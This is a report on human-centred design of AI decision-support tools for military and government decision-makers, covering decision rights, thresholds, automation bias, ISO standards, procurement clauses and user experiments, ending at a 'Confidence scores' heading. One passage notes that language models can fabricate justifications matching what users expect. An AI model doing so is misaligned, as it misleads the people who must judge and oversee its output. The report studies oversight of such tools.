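# Human-centred AI design and nontechnical decision-makers in military and government

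## Who decides about AI in armed forces and government, and what does a system give them?

Human-centred design means developing a system around the tasks, abilities and limits of the people who use it or are affected by it, and testing it with them. In armed forces and government, many of these people are commanders, ministers, agency heads, judges and caseworkers who have never built or tested an AI system. This report calls them "nontechnical decision-makers", meaning people who have the authority to buy, approve or direct an AI system, or to act on its output, but no training in how to build or test such systems.

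Much of the software that reaches these decision-makers is decision support, which gives a person information, a score, a ranking or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, lists military uses that include spotting friendly and enemy forces in imagery, planning routes, allocating medical care and drafting plans. Some of these tools are already used in war. Ukraine uses several to combine battlefield sensor data, and US Central Command reportedly used one, Maven Smart System, extensively against Iran, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In civilian government, similar software can affect a person's access to housing, credit, employment or public services.

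People who want to keep "a human decision" in military and government AI may mean any of four decisions. Different people make these decisions, sometimes years apart.

### Four decisions

The US military has a special approval procedure for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires approval before formal development and again before fielding, each time from the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries. Some weapons are exempt, including some supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against incoming attack. The directive covers only weapon systems, so a stand-alone program that sorts intelligence reports or drafts plans for a headquarters needs none of these approvals, even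 if it strongly influences a commander's choice of target.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, sets the equivalent rules for US civilian agencies. Every agency must have a Chief AI Officer, and each large agency must also have an AI governance board chaired by an official at deputy secretary level. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on rights or safety. Before deploying such AI, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. Someone outside the development work must review the assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. An existing official needs significant AI expertise to become Chief AI Officer, but the memorandum doesn't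 require this of the board's chair.

Someone then has to set the rules for use, including the threshold. Many systems score each item, and the threshold is the score above which an item reaches a person. In an invented example, a program scans images of an area that holds 100 missile launchers. With a high threshold, it flags 50 objects, of which 45 are launchers. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are correctly labelled, is 90 per cent, but it misses 55 launchers. With a lower threshold, it flags 160 objects, of which 80 are launchers. Precision drops to 50 per cent, but it misses only 20 launchers. An engineer can report both sets of figures but cannot say which setting is better, because that depends on how much harm a false alarm or a miss would do.

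Setting the threshold is therefore a decision for commanders. Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use decision support, and prepare those forces to adjust software settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. Kahn and colleagues think that the Israeli military's use of Lavender, a system for identifying suspected combatants in Gaza, reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. A civilian agency makes the same kind of choice when it decides how high a fraud score must be before it opens an inquiry. Programme managers may well make that choice without thinking of it as a policy decision. Waiving a safeguard for high-impact AI is more formal. Only the Chief AI Officer can do it, and must do so in writing and without delegating the power.

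The decision most people picture is whether to act on a single output, as when an officer approves a strike, a caseworker stops a payment, or a minister orders a diplomatic response. "Human in the loop" means that a person must approve an output before it takes effect, rather than the system proceeding unless someone intervenes. Directive 3000.09 sets a looser standard, requiring designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, has pointed out that the Pentagon did not explain the phrase when it revised the directive. The civilian memorandum puts more weight on training, and requires operators of high-impact AI to be trained periodically in how to interpret and act on their specific system's output. A system can still count as high-impact when a person is involved in the process.

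Finally, someone has to answer for the result. In the US military, anyone who authorises the use of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, directs its use or operates it must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, so commanders as well as operators have this duty. A civilian agency keeps on file the signature of whoever accepted the risk, and a person harmed by the decision must, where appropriate, have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal.

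The people who set up an AI system and those who use it may barely know one another. A caseworker who has to explain a wrongly stopped payment may have had no say in the threshold that flagged the case. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) uses the word "integrators" for those who work between developers and users: project managers, human-factors specialists, lawyers and others who fit a system into existing procedures and make sure users can interpret and question what it displays. The article is about the decision to go to war, but the gap it describes between developers and users is also easy to recognise in a benefits office. Its argument rests on concepts and historical cases, and it does not measure what integrators achieve.

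### Three levels of output

Müller and colleagues also sort outputs into three levels by the human work each would otherwise require. Decision-makers can check outputs more fully at some levels than at others.

At the lowest level, software identifies an object, such as an enemy vehicle in an image. Junior staff would otherwise do this, and anyone with the image and some training can check the result.

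At the middle level, software infers a pattern from many reports, such as a change in enemy movements or communications. This is normally a job for trained analysts. To check the pattern, someone has to go back to the reports and ask whether it is real or only reflects where the sensors were pointing.

At the highest level, software does work that senior analysts would otherwise do. It takes in a broad range of data and produces likely scenarios, perhaps with a recommended course of action. These outputs are almost impossible to check. If a government strikes first because a system classed troop movements as preparation for an attack, nobody will find out what the other side would have done.

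Probasco and colleagues also distinguish predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people. Engineers can model how a munition breaks apart, but nobody has accurate models or directly observed data for human interactions, and a question like "What will the enemy do?" keeps some uncertainty however good the software becomes. Research they cite found that few tactical or operational models outside physics have ever been adequately validated. Commanders still use such models to structure a decision or challenge their own assumptions, which is defensible as long as nobody mistakes the result for a forecast. Commercial products make that mistake easier, since many combine awareness, planning and prediction in one package. A detected vehicle and a guess about enemy intentions can appear side by side on the same screen and look equally reliable.

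*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior UK officials worked through a fictional threat to an election, using fictional outputs from a classification system. The officials generally had more confidence in AI for identifying events than for working out their causes. They saw its output as a reason to investigate further, but not as enough on its own to justify high-stakes action. This is weak evidence because the group was small and knew it was being observed, which the researchers warn may have changed how it behaved.

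### What happens to uncertainty on the way up

The officials in that exercise at least knew that AI was used to produce the material. A senior leader often sees an AI output only after analysts have summarised it and combined it with other sources, and each summary leaves something out.

Hughes and colleagues set out how this should work in British intelligence. Analysts start with error rates, precision and recall (the share of real cases that the system finds) at different thresholds, and the origin of the training data. They reduce these to the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and from those derive a single rating of statistical confidence. That rating helps determine the standard phrases about probability and confidence in the final report. The analysts remain responsible for judging the technical measures, and a busy minister can accept the wording without examining them.

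This is sensible, but a single rating can hide how a model's performance varies with conditions. "Moderate confidence" could describe a model that is right two times in three under all conditions, or one that is nearly always right by day and useless at night. A minister deciding about a night operation needs to know which, and can't tell from the rating alone. Hughes and colleagues partly address this by recommending that more technical detail be available on request, with optional expert briefings before high-stakes meetings. But a reader has to know that there is something to ask about, and only a minority of the officials in their own exercise requested more technical detail.

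Intelligence assessments omitted caveats long before AI. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on Iraqi weapons, which Hughes and colleagues take as one of their starting points, found that several key judgements did not properly reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them. Leaders want AI to reduce uncertainty, as researchers at CSET have observed, but relying on it introduces new uncertainty about whether the system will fail and what will happen if it does. Models can also state their own uncertainty, but researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, treat what analysts do with those statements, and how far the statements affect their trust and reliance, as open questions.

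### Following advice and rejecting it

Trust is the expectation that a system will perform as it should, while reliance is the act of following its output. A caseworker may distrust a risk score but follow it anyway because she has no time to write the justification required for departing from it. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs on the task at hand. A system can fail in a setting that differs from its training data, so a commander's well-founded trust from one campaign may be misplaced in the next.

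Automation bias is relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues divide it into errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, rejecting an algorithm's advice when following it would give better results.

A single piece of advice can turn out in four ways:

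| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Good decision with the system's help | Lost benefit; as a habit, a sign of algorithm aversion |
| **The advice is wrong** | Error of commission; as a habit, a sign of automation bias | The person corrects the system |

Errors of omission fit the table if the system's silence counts as advice that nothing is wrong. One bad outcome does not prove a bias, because someone who follows a system with a good record may have acted reasonably and been unlucky once.

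Officials can fail by following wrong advice or by rejecting right advice, and a warning against one failing may increase the other by more than it reduces the first. Suppose that a system gives yes-or-no advice and is right in 80 cases out of 100. An official who always follows it gets 80 right. After a briefing on automation bias, she starts to reject half of the advice but is no better at telling which advice is wrong. The briefing halves the wrong advice she follows, from 20 pieces to 10, but she also rejects 40 pieces of right advice and gets only 50 cases right.

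To do better than the system alone, she must reject more wrong advice than right advice. Right advice is four times as common here, so she must reject wrong advice at more than four times the rate of right advice. If the system is right 95 times in 100, she must reject it at more than nineteen times the rate. A supervisor therefore has to be more discerning when the system is better, but there is reason to think people become less so. Lyell and Coiera, in a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

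Counting right answers treats all mistakes as equal, but some are worse than others. A commander may accept missing many valid targets to avoid one strike on a family home, and by that standard an official with fewer right answers could still be doing the better job. Strong automation bias rules out aversion to the same system, as Kahn and colleagues point out, but a lack of bias does not imply aversion. A person without the bias may have learned when to follow the system's advice. Decision-makers need this ability, and neither a general warning nor a general reassurance teaches it.

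Requiring a person to approve a system's output does not ensure that the final decision is better. *Trust in AI*, a paper by Balis and O'Neill for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, argues that insisting on "meaningful human control" is no longer an adequate response to concerns about military AI, because the technology is so widespread and advancing so fast. A person in the loop can help only if she knows something the system does not take into account or can see where it tends to fail, and also has the time and standing to refuse. Whether a human decision improves on the machine's output therefore depends on the system, the person and the organisation.

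## What does human-centred design require of an AI system?

Project managers who want to build a system around its users can follow *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), better known as ISO 9241-210. It is an international standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. The current edition differs little from the 2010 one. ISO confirmed it again in 2025, but it predates the chatbots that armed forces now buy. The standard applies to vending machines as well as military software, and it does not cover health or safety in detail.

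The definitions matter most for decision-makers. ISO counts anyone who uses a system's output as a user, so a commander who only reads a summary is a user. It chose the term "human-centred" over "user-centred" because systems also affect people who never use them. It wants designers to identify everyone a system could affect, directly or indirectly, including a family living next to a possible target.

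ISO defines usability as the extent to which particular users can achieve particular goals in a particular setting. Its three parts are effectiveness (how accurate and complete the results are), efficiency (the time, effort and money used to get them) and satisfaction. Because usability depends on the user, the goal and the setting, software that works well for an analyst at a desk may be useless to a commander in a moving vehicle.

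ISO's method is a cycle of four activities. Designers describe the context of use, specify what users require, produce a design and evaluate it. They then return to whichever activity the evaluation suggests needs revising. AI makes all four activities harder.

### A tool that ranks targets

An army division wants software to find mobile enemy targets, such as rocket launchers and command vehicles, which may drive off within six minutes. The tool takes in drone video, radar tracks and intercepted radio signals. It labels the objects it finds, scores them and lists the ten with the highest scores. A targeting analyst operates the tool, and the commander sees a summary of the top three and decides whether to strike. Civilians live in villages across the area.

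The example is invented but realistic. The US military used AI tools to help prioritise the more than 13,000 targets it struck in its war on Iran, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover such tools, so what the buyer asks for matters a lot.

### Describing the context of use

The design team starts by finding out who will use the tool, for what, with what resources and in what surroundings. ISO includes social and organisational surroundings as well as physical ones. The team profiles each group of users and records how they do the work now.

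Suppose the team times the analysts at work and finds that passing the order and firing takes two of the six minutes, and briefing the commander takes one. That leaves three minutes to check candidates against the original video. Each check takes about ninety seconds, so the analyst can check only two of the ten, and at least one of the three in the commander's summary will be unchecked. A contract that requires only "human review" would hide this shortfall.

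With AI, the team also has to describe the model's training data. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks very different. If the ranking tool was trained on vehicles in a summer desert and the division will fight in wooded farmland in winter, the team should note that difference when describing the context.

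Skewed data are harder to notice. Probasco and colleagues warn that one sensor can flood the data stream from a single area, so that people and computers both rely on it too much. Data can also be skewed because some enemies hide or deceive better than others. If the division's drones fly mostly over the north, most of the list will come from the north, and the commander may conclude that the enemy is there. Someone has to compare the list with the flight records to find the mistake, because the analysts see the same list and interviewing them won't reveal it.

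### Specifying what people require

Next the team turns needs into requirements that it can test. It should set a separate minimum accuracy for each situation that matters, because a tool can meet an overall requirement while performing badly in one of them. Suppose the ranking tool must label at least 90 per cent of objects correctly, and a trial uses 1,000 objects. The tool correctly labels 95 per cent of the 900 in open country, but only 60 per cent of the 100 in villages, where most civilians are. It still passes, because it labels 915 objects correctly overall, or 91.5 per cent.

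The ranking can also mislead. Suppose the tool scores each target by multiplying the probability that its label is right by its military value on a scale of 1 to 10. A launcher with a 95 per cent probability and a value of 6 scores 5.7. A possible command vehicle with a 60 per cent probability and a value of 10 scores 6.0 and ranks first. A commander who assumes that the top target is the most certain would be wrong, so she needs to see the two numbers separately.

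The people involved need different things from the tool:

| | What they need | What the team could require | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Analyst, who operates the tool** | To find the basis of a score quickly | Every candidate links to its original video or signal; a warning appears in conditions that nobody has tested | Plant errors and count how many analysts catch in three minutes |
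| **Commander, who sees a summary** | To know what is uncertain and what nobody has checked | The summary marks unchecked candidates and separates certainty from military value | Ask commanders, after a short look, which candidate is most likely to be wrong |
| **People who may be harmed** | Not to be mistaken for a target or killed beside one | A stricter error limit in villages; a recent check for civilians; a record that investigators can use | Include farm machinery, buses and lorries in the trials; let outsiders examine the results |

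A commander's display needs to differ from the analyst's in more than length. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a language model that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer. They argue that giving the same tool to a senior commander would be irresponsible, because she may lack the background to spot a missed indicator or an invented fact.

ISO calls for users to take an active part throughout development, and the division can easily have analysts and commanders work with the designers. It can't do this with residents of enemy-held villages, so it has to rely on stand-ins, such as legal advisers, specialists in civilian harm and people who know the area. These stand-ins will need some authority over the design, because a requirement that nobody defends is easy to drop when the project runs late.

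### Dividing the work between person and machine

A design also has to settle which tasks the software does. The standard's forerunner, ISO's *Human-centred design processes for interactive systems* (1999), listed an appropriate division of functions between users and technology among its principles. The current edition does not list this division among its six principles, although designing users' tasks is still part of the design work.

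*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a common way to think about dividing work between people and machines. It starts from the premise that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The model splits a task into four stages, which are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For choosing an action, the model uses a scale of ten levels. At the first level, the computer gives no help. Over the next three, it offers all the options, then a few, then a single recommendation. At level five it acts once a person approves, and at level six it acts unless a person stops it in time. At level ten it acts without consulting or informing anyone.

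The ranking tool automates the first two stages almost completely. It is low on the scale for choosing an action, since it narrows the options to a few, and it has no part in firing. Even so, it can make most of the selection. Suppose the sensors pick up 5,000 objects. The software discards 4,990 of them before the analyst sees anything, and the commander makes the formal decision among three. She may still notice an ambulance listed under the wrong label, but if the tool leaves out the most dangerous launcher, the list gives her no way to tell. The team could let analysts search the discarded objects, or show them a random few each day.

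According to lecture slides hosted by NASA, the US space agency, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, but designers can reduce those problems by making the automation transparent enough for people to follow the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning are more sceptical about models of this sort. Drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies in which people controlled complex industrial processes, they report that human-factors models were of little use in predicting performance. Their full paper on that evidence was still in preparation when they wrote. The four stages are still a good checklist for finding out where software has taken over a choice. They can't predict how well a particular analyst and a particular tool will do together, so the division has to run its own trials.

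A rule from civil aviation is useful for the analyst's job. FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of human-factors requirements from the US Federal Aviation Administration, requires designers to give users an active role through "relevant and meaningful tasks", however much of the system is automatic. People who only watch lose track of what is happening, respond more slowly in an emergency and may eventually lose the skill to take over. An analyst who only presses "approve" has no active role. Requiring her to identify the vehicle from the video before she sees the tool's label would give her one, though the extra step would take some of her three minutes.

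Language models add another difficulty because they can give convincing reasons for wrong answers. Probasco and colleagues warn that such models can fabricate a justification that matches what the user expects instead of how they reached the answer, and that people may then accept more wrong recommendations. For the team, a link to the video is safer than a sentence under each candidate explaining its rank, because the analyst can look for herself. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given display helps people judge an output.

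The tool should also have narrow limits. Some companies market chatbots as all-purpose assistants that identify units, analyse intelligence, draft plans and send commands to drones. Probasco and colleagues expect operators to push such products beyond their tested uses, often without realising it. If the ranking tool has a chat window, it should decline to predict, for example, whether the enemy will attack tonight.

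### Evaluating the design with users

ISO calls for evaluation to begin with early designs and continue through final acceptance and use. The division can start before it has working software by giving commanders a mocked-up list on paper and asking what they would do. If several of them assume the item listed first is the most certain, the team has found a serious fault in an afternoon.

Once the software works, the team has to verify and validate it. Verification checks whether the product meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does the job its buyers intended where they intend to use it. The tool that gets 91.5 per cent of its labels right passes verification against a 90 per cent requirement, but it fails validation if the division plans to use it around villages.

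Validation has to include people. A sensible trial would give the same scenarios to staff without the tool, to the tool alone and to staff with the tool, and compare the decisions. Some scenarios should contain planted errors that look plausible, such as a decoy launcher or a grain lorry with a similar outline. The division needs the results from staff alone and from the tool alone to tell whether the software helped the staff and whether the staff improved on the software.

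Showing that errors are rare requires a large trial. Suppose the tool is allowed to label no more than 1 in 100 civilian vehicles as military. A tool with a true error rate of 5 per cent would still get through 50 test vehicles without a mistake about one time in thirteen. The team needs about 300 vehicles in a row without a mistake before it can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 100. Even then, the result holds only if the test vehicles resemble the ones in the villages.

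### Repeating the cycle in use

Designers repeat the cycle because nobody can specify every detail of an interaction at the start. People often discover what they need only when they see a proposed solution. With AI, designers need to keep repeating the cycle after delivery, because seasons change, the enemy learns what the tool looks for, and the supplier may update the model.

Probasco and colleagues give practical advice for this stage. Commanders should be able to reverse a deployment, and should end or adjust it when conditions change in ways that affect the software. Units should log how they use a tool and share its performance figures with data scientists and testers. Leaders should keep reassessing whether the unit as a whole can use the tool as its commander intends. Each unit should also have a responsible AI officer, like the safety officers many units already have. This officer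 would advise operators, pass on new information and report incidents to a higher authority. A central archive would collect the reports, and the military would publish at least some of them.

In the ranking example, suppose snow falls and analysts start to overturn one village candidate in five, up from one in twenty. The responsible AI officer notices this in the logs and reports it. The commander stops using the tool for villages. The design team goes back to the context of use, finds that the training data contain almost no snow, and gathers more.

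This is good advice, but it rests on analogy. Probasco and colleagues drew on earlier research and a survey of tools that are in use, on offer or under development, and they acknowledge that they do not know exactly how these systems work inside. They offer no evidence that units with responsible AI officers make fewer mistakes. The logs also omit mistakes that the unit does not notice. If a strike destroys a grain lorry and the unit records it as a launcher, the log counts the strike as a success, and developers may train the next version of the model on that record. Someone outside the unit therefore has to investigate a sample of strikes, including those that nobody has complained about.

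### Writing the requirements into a contract

Defence buyers can make human-factors work binding by citing a standard. MIL-STD-1472, the US military's human engineering standard, contains design criteria for equipment such as displays, controls and workspaces. Other countries use it too. Australia's military aviation safety authority, DASA, requires designers of defence aircraft to meet an edition of MIL-STD-1472, an older British defence standard, or the relevant American or European civil rules.

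Britain's current standard is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2021), or Def Stan 00-251. It sets requirements as terms between the ministry, as buyer, and a supplier. According to the introduction to the previous edition, the ministry's *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems Part 0* (2016), some requirements concern the supplier's process, some the users and some the system itself. They apply to every British defence purchase with a human element, whatever its size or length. The two parties can agree to adapt how the supplier demonstrates compliance, and by how much. That flexibility makes sense for a small software purchase, but it also lets a hurried buyer ask for very little.

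The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 912 Part 1*, the policy behind the standard, binds the ministry itself. It treats the people who operate, maintain and support equipment as part of the capability that the ministry is buying. Australia has moved in a similar direction. The Australian Department of Defence's *Change Log ASDEFCON (Strategic Materiel)* (2026) records that in July 2026 the department updated the human engineering programme in its standard contract for major equipment to one for "human system integration", a term that usually covers staffing, training and safety as well as equipment design.

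A general standard can't contain the figures for a particular tool, so the buyer has to supply them. The FAA's "meaningful tasks" are a good aim, but a supplier and a buyer could disagree over whether a task is meaningful. They would have less to disagree about if the contract required analysts to catch eight of ten planted errors within three minutes, in snow as well as in summer. A commander with no technical training can help write such a clause because it describes her own staff's work.

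### Reliability and "cognitive fit"

All of these tests assume that somebody can eventually find out whether an output was right. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) argues that this assumption fails for much of what commanders will want from AI. Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, accepts that reliability is a reasonable standard for software that identifies vehicles, since people can check its answers and retrain it. He thinks it is a poor standard for software that drafts plans or predicts what an enemy intends. A plan may fail despite being the best one available, or succeed by coincidence.

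Pfaff borrows the distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer, which more data and computing power can bring people closer to, while a mystery has no objectively correct solution. The launcher's current location is a puzzle, and how the enemy commander will respond to its loss is a mystery. For mysteries, Pfaff wants commanders to judge the "cognitive fit" of people, software, data and procedures taken together.

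He divides fit into three parts. Representational fit is whether the whole arrangement detects the relevant information and presents it accurately and clearly, at an acceptable cost. Inferential fit is whether it produces plausible, coherent explanations that suit the situation and can guide action, instead of relying on spurious correlations. Adaptive fit is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether feedback changes how people interpret the situation and how software represents it. Commanders and their staffs would assess all three in every round of decisions and watch for signs that their understanding no longer matched events.

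Pfaff's case against reliability draws partly on work by John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it. This can happen, but it depends on how often the tool is wrong and how many of its errors staff catch. Suppose a tool is wrong 10 times in 100 and staff catch half of the errors, so 5 get through. A better tool is wrong only 6 times in 100, but staff relax and catch one error in ten, so slightly more get through, 5.4 on average. If the better tool is wrong only twice in 100, no more than 2 errors get through even when nobody checks. A buyer should measure how many errors remain after human checking rather than assume that a less reliable tool is safer.

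The line between puzzles and mysteries is also less sharp than Pfaff suggests, because some forecasts about human intentions can be tested. Nobody can prove that a single 70 per cent forecast was right, but if a system makes 200 such forecasts that enemy units will move within a day, about 140 should come true. If only 90 do, the forecasts are unreliable. This test needs many similar cases with clear outcomes, so it works for daily movements but not for whether a government will start a war.

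Where such checks aren't available, Pfaff is right that the model's accuracy scores can't determine whether to act. His alternative is still unproven, because he presents a conceptual argument without an experiment or a scale for measuring fit. Adaptive fit also depends on feedback, which commanders lack when they can't tell a good plan from a lucky one. His advice is most useful as a set of questions for exercises. For example, an instructor could change the enemy's behaviour halfway through and time how long the staff and their software take to detect the change.

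### Satisfied users and other people's interests

A team can consult users at every step and still produce a tool that they like but that doesn't improve their decisions. ISO's definition of usability partly addresses this problem because it includes accurate and complete results, and ISO says it is a misconception that usability means only ease of use. But ISO measures results against the users' goals. If a division's goal is to strike more targets per day, a tool that doubles the number of strikes is effective by that measure, even if more of them hit the wrong target.

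Speed and satisfaction are much easier to measure than good judgement. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven Smart System to do with 20 people the targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. This compares only staff numbers, and a buyer would also need to know whether the choice of targets got better or worse. If the amount of work stayed the same, each person now handles a hundred times as much and has far less time to question any one item.

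The advice from Probasco and colleagues holds up fairly well against this objection. They treat users' biases and the pressure on commanders to do more with fewer people as risks, and they want outside specialists to see the performance figures. Cognitive fit is more vulnerable to it. Staff who judge whether an explanation is plausible, coherent and useful for action may rate a fabricated one highly, since language models are good at producing text with those qualities. Pfaff requires explanations to avoid spurious correlations, but staff can't check that by reading them. They need tests with planted errors and records of outcomes, which brings back some of the reliability testing he wants to move beyond.

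Better measurement can't remove a conflict of interest between the people who use a system and the people it affects. Pfaff compares trust in a human-machine system to a predator's trust in its senses, and remarks that predators need to catch only some of the prey they chase. A predator that misses loses its own meal, but when a commander strikes the wrong vehicle, the people inside it suffer most of the harm. A system could therefore fit its environment well enough for the division to win and still be intolerable to the people who live there.

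The ranking tool has this conflict built into it. Checking every village candidate takes ninety seconds, and in that time some launchers will escape and fire again, perhaps killing soldiers in the division. Skipping the check moves the danger onto the villagers. Both groups have a serious claim to protection. As with the threshold, the commander has to make the choice herself, within the limits set by the law of war. The design team can estimate how many launchers would escape and how many mistakes would follow at each setting, and record which one she chose.

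A benefits agency faces a milder version of this problem when caseworkers want a short list of suspected frauds and claimants don't want their payments stopped by mistake. Unlike the army, though, the agency can find claimants and pay them to test the system. They can show whether a letter explains why a payment stopped, and whether someone without a lawyer can use the appeal form. Caseworkers are unlikely to learn either from their own screens.

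## Which ways of presenting an AI output help people judge it?

A caseworker checking suspected fraud may see an AI's score alone, the score with reasons, or nothing until she has recorded her own view. Her preference won't show which option helps her judge the case, so experimenters mix right and wrong advice, vary the display, and count how often people follow each kind of advice. They need both counts because a display that simply makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy whenever the AI is better at the task than they are.

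### Explanations

Designers add explanations hoping that people will notice faulty reasoning and reject advice based on it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks. After screening, about 100 remained in each group. Some groups judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI got 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions right, about as well as people did alone.

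Earlier experiments mostly used an AI that was far better than its users. In one that Bansal and colleagues cite, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent. They could have improved just by agreeing with the AI more often, so the result doesn't show that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

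In the new experiment, one group worked alone and another saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument prepared by one of the researchers. People who saw only the answer and the score got 89 per cent of the beer reviews right, compared with 82 per cent for people alone and 84 per cent for the AI alone. People who also saw highlights got 88 per cent right, and the one-point difference could easily be chance. On all three tasks, no type of explanation significantly raised accuracy above what people achieved with just the answer and the score.

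With the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer were more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and these two effects largely cancelled out. With the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes about books were easy to spot, and participants may have learned to rely on it less.

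Visual explanations can mislead specialists too. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. In one of them, 92 radiologists read mammograms, some with heatmaps that marked the areas the AI based its suggestion on. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, radiologists tended to diagnose disease that wasn't there, probably because they concentrated on the marked areas and neglected the rest. A targeting analyst could make the same mistake if an AI wrongly drew a box around a grain lorry.

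Changing the amount of detail in an explanation does not reliably protect people from bad AI advice. Among 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, the simplest explanations were the most misleading when the AI was wrong. In a study of 1,403 people choosing between job candidates, complex explanations added mental effort and did not protect people from bad advice. Explanations did reduce reliance on wrong answers in a study of 731 people solving mazes, but only under certain conditions, such as when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use.

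The maze result suggests giving people something they can check quickly. For example, showing a caseworker two payslips that don't match lets her compare them herself, instead of just giving her a reason to believe the software, as "possible unreported income" does. This is an inference from one study. In their review, Romeo and Conti excluded conference papers, including the one by Bansal and colleagues, and they acknowledge that their search missed several relevant studies. They also did not combine the results into a single estimate. Their conclusion that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate still agrees with the larger experiment.

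### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. They tried "cognitive forcing", a step that makes people think about the case before accepting advice. According to studies they cite, such steps have improved medical diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias has.

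The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and, for each meal, had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove in 75 per cent of the pictures. In some rounds participants had no AI, and in others they saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Each remaining round used one of three thinking steps: participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice first and then revise it if they wished, or wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

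The table gives the share of answers that named the right ingredient to remove. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two.

| | All pictures | AI wrong | AI right (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 42% | 49% | 40% |
| **Suggestion and explanation shown at once** | 56% | 8% | 72% |
| **Suggestion and explanation after a thinking step** | 57% | 27% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64 per cent of the time. The thinking steps cut this to 48 per cent. They also raised accuracy on these pictures, a quarter of the total, from 8 to 27 per cent. That should have added nearly five points to overall accuracy, but it rose by only one. People seem to have lost most of the gain by doubting suggestions that were right, although the gap in the last column is so small that it could be chance.

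The thinking steps therefore changed which mistakes people made more than how many they made. A commander worried about wrong strikes should still accept that change, while an agency that sends food vouchers to people in an emergency might refuse it. Neither should expect the steps to undo the harm of bad advice, because even with them, people did far worse on the pictures the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

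The benefit is less certain on a stricter measure, which also required people to choose the best replacement ingredient. With the steps, they followed wrong suggestions 26 per cent of the time instead of 30, a difference that could be chance. The steps helped participants who enjoy hard thinking more than the rest. When the AI was wrong, those participants went from 2 to 11 per cent right on the stricter measure, while the rest went from 3 to 6 per cent, which could also be chance.

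Participants found the thinking steps more complex than seeing the suggestion immediately. The more they liked or trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong. A buyer who weights satisfaction scores heavily could therefore reject the display that best protects people from errors.

In the "choose first" version, an analyst identifies a vehicle from the video before she sees the tool's label. Romeo and Conti describe evidence for and against it. In experiments on judging a defendant's guilt, participants who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. But radiologists and cardiologists in another study made more accurate diagnoses overall when they saw the AI's advice first, even though wrong advice then misled them more. Those who had to decide first sometimes kept their own view despite good advice, and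 when the AI agreed with them, they could later trust it too much. Choosing first is a sensible precaution when staff are good at the task, but it makes decisions worse when the tool is much better than they are.

### Confidence scores

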